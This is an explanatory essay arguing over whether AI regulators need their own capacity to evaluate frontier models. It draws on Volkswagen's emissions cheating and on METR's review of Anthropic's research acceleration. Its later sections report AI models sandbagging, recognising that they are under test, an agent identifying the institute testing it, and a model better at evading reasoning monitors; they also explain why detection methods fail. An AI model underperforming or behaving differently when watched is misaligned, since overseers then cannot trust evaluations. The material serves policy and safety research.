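# The case that AI regulators must be able to evaluate frontier models themselves

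## What it means for a regulator to test an AI model, and why some say it must

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well the safeguards against its misuse work. The companies that train frontier models, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They evaluate their models before release and publish many of the results. Since 2023 several governments have hired staff to run their own evaluations. Some people in AI policy consider this a sensible investment. Others argue that a government without such staff cannot oversee frontier models at all, because it will always depend on others to tell it what the models do.

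Three public bodies recur in the debate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside a government department. It says it tests leading models before and after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does similar work within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. CAISI has recently been renamed again, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its reports up to the summer of 2026 use the old initials.

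AISI and CAISI test models, but neither is a regulator. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI got its access back after 17 days. AISI also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Britain, Japan, Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and the European Union all built the capacity to test first and put off requiring developers to submit to tests. So when people say that "the regulator" must be able to test,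 the skills they have in mind often sit in a body that has no regulatory role.

### What an evaluation consists of

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year of testing, explains the main methods. The cheapest is the automated question set. Evaluators ask the model open-ended questions in a field such as chemistry, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by specialists. The evaluators check its grades against scores from human experts. They can test a wide range of material this way, but the questions poorly reflect how people use a model, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

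In an agent task, the model works towards a goal over many steps. The evaluators give it the goal and a "scaffold", which consists of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. AISI makes heavy use of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. These are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or does not. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a related test that measures whether a model can develop a complete working attack from a known software vulnerability.

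In expert probing, usually called red teaming, a specialist has an extended conversation with the model. At AISI, the specialist either works through the defined steps of a particular crime to see how far the model helps with each, or starts from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explores. People notice things in these sessions that a question set would miss. But the sessions cover fewer cases, because human time is expensive and testers usually run each scenario only once.

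Uplift studies test whether people do better with the model than without it. One group attempts a task with the model's help, another with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the evaluators compare the results. Evaluators need a harmless task that still lets them learn something about a harmful one, which makes these studies slow and hard to design. They have not yet settled on standard practices. NIST published its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), only on 24 November 2026, and is accepting comments until February 2027.

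Finally, evaluators test a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, by trying to get past them. A safeguard may be training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a filter that blocks them. When the US institute examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, its researchers got past the built-in safeguards with methods that were already public, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025). To test what a model could do if its safeguards failed, AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals, and for the ability to switch other protections off.

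With all these methods, a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, more tools, extra training or a larger computing budget. UK AISI admits it is far from eliciting as much as a determined and capable user might. Testers can also overstate a model's ability by tuning it on the tasks they later use to score it. A result therefore depends partly on the testers' skill.

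Testers also have little time, because a developer with a finished model wants to release it. So AISI sorted its tests into three tiers and moved to more intensive tests only when the lighter ones revealed something worrying.

| Tier | What the testers do | What prompts it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A first look for possible concerns | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
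| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the previous best models | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes uplift studies | A large jump in capability, or worrying Tier 2 results | Several weeks |

AISI described this tiered testing as a pilot and as the state it hoped to reach. Its weakness is that if an automated test in the lower tiers misses a dangerous ability, nothing triggers the slower tests that might have caught it. AISI lists the reliability of the lower tiers as an open scientific question. To save time, it also writes its methods, and even a draft of its report, before the model arrives, so much of the work of an evaluation is design work done before anyone has touched the model.

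### Reading, re-running and designing

"Being able to evaluate a model" can mean different things. At the least demanding level, officials read a developer's report and ask, for example, how many attempts the model had at each task, what tools it could use, and why the report skips a risk that last year's report covered. This takes technical knowledge but no access to the model.

A government with access, computers and engineers can also re-run the developer's tests. This will expose a wrong number but not a badly chosen test, because the officials are using the developer's questions and method.

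Designing a new evaluation is harder. Staff must choose which harm to test for, work out how a model could contribute to it, write tasks that stand in for steps in that process, and decide in advance what score would be alarming.

A regulator need not gain these abilities in order. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the part each member played in three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. Its example of "execution without design" is the AI Office, which ran tests that others had designed. Kenya's institute, by contrast, wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 exercise, but according to the published record, the exercise's lead ran them, and the scoring followed the lead's framework. Three exercises are limited evidence, and the AI Office may be able to do more on its own than it did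 in them. But they show that taking part in a government test does not prove that an institute could mount one itself.

The "must" in the argument refers to the most demanding level, in-house evaluation, in which a government's own staff design, run and interpret the tests. Hardly anyone would object to the weaker demand that regulators be able to read a technical report. In-house evaluation requires staff who could build a test if no suitable one existed, and who can tell whether an outside test measures the right thing. It does not require officials to build every test from nothing, which would be unreasonable and does not match what the institutes do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry test to help government agencies judge the risk from models, through a partnership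 with CAISI.

### The argument

Whittlestone and Clark made this case in 2021, before the institutes existed. Their paper, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer. They gave three reasons for doing the core of the work inside government. The results would fit policymakers' needs, because the people measuring and the people deciding would work closely together. The public sector would gain people who could analyse advancing technology. And governments could later use the same equipment to study new questions, relying less on outsiders.

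They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the gap to release systems whose harms fell on other people. Officials, taken by surprise, would legislate in a hurry. Industry would then pay for measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests.

UK AISI later argued that any independent evaluator, public or private, can check developers' claims without a conflict of interest, help developers find weaknesses, advance the science of testing and prepare governments for what is coming. It listed only one advantage specific to state evaluators, which is that they can bring national security information and expertise to the test.

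Put together from these and later writings, the argument has five premises.

1. Developers gain from favourable results.
2. A developer's report, taken alone, does not show what the developer left out.
3. Tests wear out, and somebody must keep redesigning them.
4. People learn to judge tests by running them.
5. Private evaluators cannot meet all of a state's needs.

From these the proponents conclude that a state needs its own staff to design, run and interpret evaluations.

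The easiest part of the case to accept is that developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares this to a company auditing its own accounts, which is a problem even if everyone involved is honest. Developers do have good reason to find faults early, since they lose customers when a model fails publicly, but they have much less reason to publish what they find. Self-assessment is nonetheless the norm. Of the 136 legal and policy provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 90 provide for it and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

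A government tester is not necessarily impartial, however. According to NIST, CAISI's remit includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence.

Omission is a subtler problem than bias. A report can be accurate throughout and still lack the most important test, perhaps because nobody at the company thought to run it. This is why AISI values an outsider's freedom to choose which risks to examine. But testing is only one way to find what a report leaves out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends placing assessors inside the companies, where they can look at how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally and what those agents have permission to do. Questioning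 the released model would not reveal either. The risk of omission is therefore at least as strong a reason to give assessors access to companies as to have a government laboratory.

Tests become less useful over time for several reasons. Models improve until they all score near the top, which is known as saturation, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Developers may come to know the questions, which is one reason AISI wants guarantees that they will not log its tests. The models also change. Whittlestone and Clark observed in 2021 that AI systems are not static products, and AISI lists new software tools and model updates among the events that should prompt reassessment. Somebody therefore has to keep designing tests, but it doesn't follow that this must be a civil servant. In practice, the work may well fall to civil servants anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's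 *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a regime that OpenAI had proposed and found the measurement methods and the assessing institutions much less developed than the rest. Policymakers would have to build a good part of what was missing.

The claim about learning rests on the idea of tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and is acquired mainly by doing the work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises AI institutes to build their expertise by carrying out audits. This is plausible, because a person who has spent weeks trying to get a model to complete a task will be more suspicious of somebody else's low score than a person who has only read about elicitation. But nobody in this literature has measured the effect, and a government can also hire people who learned these skills elsewhere. AISI did so with its chief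 scientist and research director, who had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The argument is therefore stronger for how a government keeps such knowledge current than for how it first obtains it.

The case for testing by the state depends mostly on the last premise. The earlier premises support independent testing by anyone competent, so METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates frontier models, would do as well as a ministry. AISI argues that a state can do something METR cannot, because designing a realistic test of whether a model helps with a weapon requires knowing how an attacker would go about it, and the most detailed information on that is often highly sensitive.

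Stein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. They divided each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, compliance was costly to verify, the risks were uncertain and the possible harm to outsiders was severe. For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could handle audits of company governance and security, and tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

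The comparison is useful, but it only records who does the auditing in each industry. As Stein and colleagues say, it does not measure whether the auditing works. The classified information that qualifies a state to test models also makes the state's work hard to check. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set a classified standard for models' cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot then catch the agency's mistakes, and proposes federally funded research centres as assessors.

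### Useful or indispensable

Much of the writing in favour of government testing claims only that in-house evaluation is useful. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* asks whether the federal government should cultivate expertise in the risks of frontier models and answers "Obviously." In 2025, Brookings called for a permanent testing agency with well-paid technical staff, though companies would approach it voluntarily. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* (2025) calls for more technical expertise inside regulatory agencies generally. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, goes further, arguing that vetting before release should be mandatory and CAISI better funded. Even that requirement would fall on developers, and a legislature could in principle give the vetting to someone else.

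Whittlestone and Clark were more cautious than their successors. They expected governments to examine commercially available systems much as a customer would, and said they were not seeking privileged access to company information. Today's institutes depend on pre-deployment access, meaning access to a model before its public release. Whittlestone and Clark also thought that in most cases governments would not themselves check whether systems complied with the EU's planned AI rules, and they expected outside bodies to do some of the measuring. Their forecasts of exploitation and hurried lawmaking come close to the stronger claim that oversight fails without public capacity, but their proposal does not depend on that claim.

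Showing that government testing is useful takes different evidence from showing that it is indispensable. Government testers are useful if they find a fault and get it repaired, and according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. To show that the testers are indispensable, one would have to show that the developer, a private evaluator or an inspector would have missed the fault, and that missing it would have mattered. AISI considered the science "too nascent" for an evaluation to certify a model as safe, so a government learns much more from a test that finds a fault than from one that finds none.

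The view that the state must be able to test AI models itself has three alternatives. The first is that disclosure is enough, because the law can make developers publish their tests and safety plans, and researchers, customers and competitors will find the flaws. The second, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) develops, is that outside auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information should check both the models and the companies' claims. The third puts legal expertise ahead of technical expertise. The AI researcher David Krueger comes closest to this view. He told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that matching the companies' technical competence would be very difficult, not least because they pay so much more, and that the first step is to hold them accountable and regulate them more seriously.

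## Volkswagen, 2015: a regulated product that recognised the test

Companies that sell cars in the United States must tell regulators about any software that changes how a car's emission controls work, and must justify it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars there from 2008 to 2015 without disclosing software it had written to cheat the emissions test. The disclosure requirement failed even though the regulators were far better equipped than any AI institute is today. They had laboratories and experienced engineers, and no car could go on sale without their approval.

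### How the deception worked and how it came out

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies each group of new models. The manufacturer runs a fixed set of tests and submits the results, and the EPA repeats some of the tests at its own laboratory in Michigan. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues a separate approval. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the procedure. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds, which takes about half an hour in the main test. The sequence never changes, so engineers can compare one car with another, but every manufacturer also knows in advance exactly what a test looks like.

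In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market. The limit on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that aggravate asthma, was about to become much stricter, and the project's managers realised that they could not meet it with a car that enough people would buy. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Justice Department in January 2017, their engineers instead wrote software, known in American law as a "defeat device", that recognised the published test. The car met the limit during a test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls. Some of the engineers objected, and in November 2006 a head of engine development told them to carry on and not to get caught.

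In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. Volkswagen changed the software to recognise tests more precisely by also checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, since nobody does so when a car is tested on rollers. The company installed the new version in cars it had already sold and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

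The tests that exposed the fraud were meant to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to run them for about $69,000 (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes, through cities, on highways and up and down a mountain.

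One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third met the limit everywhere except on the mountain, where it exceeded it about tenfold. The two worst cars also passed the standard test at CARB's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. Engines normally pollute more when cold, and the engines on the road were warm, so a cold start could not explain the gap. The researchers did not allege cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both high emitters were Volkswagens.

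By April 2014, a Volkswagen task force was briefing a senior manager on the possible fines. CARB, working with the EPA, ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. CARB's deputy head, Alberto Ayala, believed for months that he was helping colleagues solve a technical problem. "They did lie through their teeth," he told Jahn (2016), in *VW's Nemesis and his Zero-Emission Dream*. CARB's engineers had also devised their own test. According to eWeek's *Volkswagen Emission Test Scheme Probably Not Industry's Only Case*, they found that the car only partly reduced its emissions at the start, then injected too little of the fluid that cleans the exhaust, and eventually stopped injecting it.

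In 2015 the regulators threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 18 August managers approved a script for concealing the defeat device at the next meeting with CARB. The following day an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently in laboratory tests and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. CARB's subsequent announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered about 482,000 cars emitting up to 40 times the limit.

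In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over these cars, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a further $4.3 billion, including a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees.

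### What the regulators' engineers added

University researchers found the anomaly on a small budget, but they could do little more because Volkswagen did not have to answer their questions. CARB's engineers could repeat the measurements, change the test and see that the company's explanations did not account for the results. An official who could only read reports would have had to weigh a university's figures against a famous engineering company's explanations, and might well have believed the company.

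It is less clear that the engineers had to be civil servants. A laboratory under contract could have run the same tests, and the West Virginia team had more or less done so already. CARB's advantage was that it both employed people who understood the measurements and had the power to withhold approval. AISI has no such power, so it would have to rely on the developer's goodwill if it made a similar discovery about a model. The case is good evidence for putting technical skill close to legal authority, but weaker evidence for state laboratories.

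CARB's skill at testing also did little good when CARB did not use it. In January 2015 it held up approval of Volkswagen's larger diesel engines until Audi, the subsidiary that had designed them, confirmed that they did not share the problem. Audi's staff gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day, while it was still pressing the parent company about the smaller engines. CARB's engineers ran two cars with the larger engines through unfamiliar test sequences only later. In a letter of 2 November, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that both showed the same behaviour, and that one had failed even the ordinary federal test.

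### Six years in the EPA's own laboratory

The first cars with the software were 2009 models. The EPA had its own laboratory throughout, but it learned of the problem only from the 2014 study. It gave its inspector general three reasons for not finding the problem sooner: diesel cars were too small a share of the market to merit special attention, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and the agency checked manufacturers' results using only the standard tests, which the software was designed to pass.

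The EPA had already handled several defeat device cases since 1973, including one against Volkswagen in 1974. According to CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on*, EPA official Christopher Grundler said the agency's tests for heavy trucks would have caught the software, but the EPA had not been using those tests on cars. Roadside sensors in Colorado had also recorded odd readings from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study, though analysts noticed this only in retrospect.

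After the scandal, the EPA added what it calls special testing, which includes variations on the standard sequences, new sequences and measurements on the road. CARB told manufacturers that it would toughen its procedures too. In January 2017, the EPA's new tests led it to accuse Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in Jeep and Ram diesels. The EPA already had the laboratory and most of the expertise before the scandal, so much of this success was due to the change of method.

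### When cheating pays

A simple inspection game, a standard exercise in game theory, shows why the method matters so much. Suppose a company gains *G* by cheating, pays a penalty *F* if the regulator catches it, and faces a chance *p* of detection. If it keeps the gain either way, cheating pays on average whenever

*G* > *p* × *F*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / *F*.

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 500, cheating stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches 100/500, or 20%. At a 10% chance, the company expects to lose 50 in penalties and still comes out 50 ahead. At 30%, it expects to lose 150 and would be better off being honest. If the regulator also takes back the gain, the threshold falls to 100/600, or about 17%.

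The chance of detection is itself the chance that the regulator tests a car multiplied by the chance that the test exposes cheating. Volkswagen's software brought the latter close to zero for the standard tests. Testing every model every week would therefore have done little to deter cheating, and so would heavier fines, because the expected penalty would still have been close to zero. Outside experts told the inspector general that the threat of fines and disgrace had seemed a sufficient deterrent, but that threat could only deter a company that expected the tests to catch cheating.

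The regulator is more likely to expose the software if it adds tests that the company cannot foresee. If each added test has an independent 10% chance of exposing the software, the chance of detection after *n* tests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Unforeseen tests | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Average profit from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 19% | 95 | 5 |
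| 3 | 27.1% | 135.5 | −35.5 |

Three fairly poor tests are enough, provided the company cannot learn the pattern. In line with this, the inspector general advised the EPA to tell manufacturers in general terms what to expect from special testing, which raises the risk they perceive, but to keep the actual methods secret.

The regulator has a limited budget, so it must weigh the cost of testing against the benefit. Suppose a perfect test costs 5 and catching a cheat is worth 100 to the public. Testing then pays for itself only if more than one company in twenty cheats. If the test catches just one cheat in ten, it pays for itself only if more than half of them cheat. When companies behave well, or seem to, testing looks wasteful, so the agency cuts it and cheating becomes profitable again. The inspector general saw this danger and urged the EPA to write special testing into its procedures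 so that it would survive tight budgets. The EPA's staff for this work had not grown since 2012, although the number of applications had.

Among other simplifications, the game treats a company as a single calculating person. At Volkswagen, some employees objected, managers overruled them, and the company paid the largest penalties.

### Models that can tell they are under test

An AI model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability or because poor elicitation failed to bring it out. Volkswagen's cars suggest another explanation, that the model has the ability but deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only during tests, a model needs some degree of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested.

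A model may notice that a task looks artificial and still do its best, so awareness of a test need not lead to deception. Awareness makes tests of conduct less reliable than tests of ability. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the testers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere.

A developer could deliberately make its model sandbag. If a low score on a chemistry test lets the developer avoid expensive safeguards or a delayed release, its motive resembles Volkswagen's and the inspection game applies unchanged. However, the measurements so far mostly concern what models do and whether testers can detect it, regardless of who is responsible.

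*White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI's staff checked data from past test runs, across a wide variety of models and tasks, for overt signs of sandbagging. They found none, though they did find some evaluation awareness and some "soft refusals". This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that underperformed convincingly would leave no overt signs, just as Volkswagen's results in the EPA's laboratory looked normal.

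The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an exercise to see how well testers could detect convincing sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance (Taylor, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and a blue team had to work out which ones. The exercise included ten detection methods, according to AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones.

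Prompting the models in different ways did not reliably bring out what they could do, but extra training worked much better. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently returned to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, point out that the game tested detection rather than mitigation. Training may remove sandbagging even when nobody can show that it was there, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends training to developers as a short-term remedy.

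Tools that read a model's internal activity have been less dependable than they first seemed. They did well when AISI's staff had instructed a model to sandbag, and worse when the staff had trained it to. All these models had been made to sandbag, so the results measure how well testers can detect sandbagging, not how often models do it of their own accord. They do suggest that a regulator would need permission to train the developer's model as well as capable staff, since testers who can only send it prompts are left with the method that failed.

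AISI also runs alignment tests, which check whether models behave as people intend. In November 2025 it published findings from such tests on three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it gave an update on its methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A model that recognises such a scenario as a test can behave as intended until the test is over.

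In another AISI experiment that month, engineers placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed-off test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But the models' system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A similar score from a model that more often recognises tests is weaker evidence of good conduct than the earlier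 model's score was.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Volkswagen's managers chose to deceive, but a model may come to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it or even knowing about it. Fines cannot deter developers from something they did not choose to do. Penalties could still help if the law punished misleading results whatever their cause, because developers would then have a reason to look for the problem. But deterrence would be less effective than it is with cars, so regulation would have to rely more on detection.

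Unpredictable tests are also less effective for AI than for cars. Volkswagen's software checked for a known pattern, so an unfamiliar sequence of speeds could defeat it. A language model can infer from context that a situation is artificial, even if it has never seen that particular test. OpenClaw had no list of AISI's tests. Varying the questions still helps when a developer has trained its model on the old ones. But when a model reasons about its surroundings, testers have to make the whole situation realistic, which is much harder.

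The West Virginia team could also measure pollution directly, because cars emit it on any ordinary drive and anybody with a car and the right instruments can record it. By contrast, few users ever ask an AI model for help with a weapon, and no responsible tester would wait for one to succeed. For everyday conduct, records of what models do when people use them for real work are a closer equivalent to the road test. Those records belong mostly to the developers and their customers, so a regulator would need a right to see them to compare a model's behaviour in and out of the laboratory.

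## Anthropic's 2026 risk report: a developer's own account and an outside check

In 2026 Anthropic let an outside organisation study its internal records to find out how much its AI models were speeding up its own research. This matters to regulators because a developer whose models help build their successors may advance faster than anyone can write tests or rules for those models. Outsiders find the speed-up hard to measure because much of the evidence concerns unreleased models.

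Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, whether the company has observed it or only expects it. The company assesses itself against that threshold in periodic risk reports. It published the second, a 186-page report covering February to July, on 14 August 2026.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in the August report that its Claude models now wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. It again rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found less conviction behind the rating this time, and noted that the company's best tests of research tasks had saturated.

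*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, also sent to METR, in which Anthropic was less sure that the speed-up was below two. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

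The public wording was therefore true to Anthropic's best guess. But readers couldn't tell from it whether the company meant 1.3 or 1.97, and it omitted the company's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

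METR (2026) had been harsher about the same section of the previous report, the February edition, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

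Outsiders could work out a little from published figures. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put that figure into several standard economic models, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and doubling a researcher's output does not necessarily make the company's AI models improve twice as fast. The public evidence gave outsiders reason to suspect a large speed-up but could not confirm it.

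### Eleven weeks with the company's records

METR's staff worked on a separate assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on staffing and computing power, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them.

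The main calculation uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A combined score can still track progress after models reach top scores on individual tests. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

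Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors), points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the data by a single jump, in which Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in April 2026, was unusually good and the underlying pace had not changed. The scores of later internal models make this much less plausible. METR dated those models by when most Anthropic employees could first use them. Nobody outside the company could have known the scores or the dates.

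METR also had to work out why progress had sped up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. One Anthropic employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said they tried far more ideas now that AI could implement an experiment that used to take a day or two. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

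Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled, that 80% share would mean Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI.

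METR's "twice" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, whereas METR compared 2026 with an earlier period in which staff already had some help from AI. Anthropic's own private wording is better evidence that the public report was too reassuring.

### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

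On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that it applied in November without conceding that the July models had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, had gone further and concluded from the assessment that the company already appeared to be past the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's work may have influenced Anthropic's decision, but the company also had its own forecasts and could have reached the same conclusion without an outside review.

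A threshold that depends on expectations gives a regulator an earlier warning than one that depends on results. But the evidence consists largely of the developer's plans and predictions, which no test of a released model would reveal.

### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

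METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions affected its analysis of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be METR's most important prediction, so it is a serious loss that readers can see little of the reasoning behind it.

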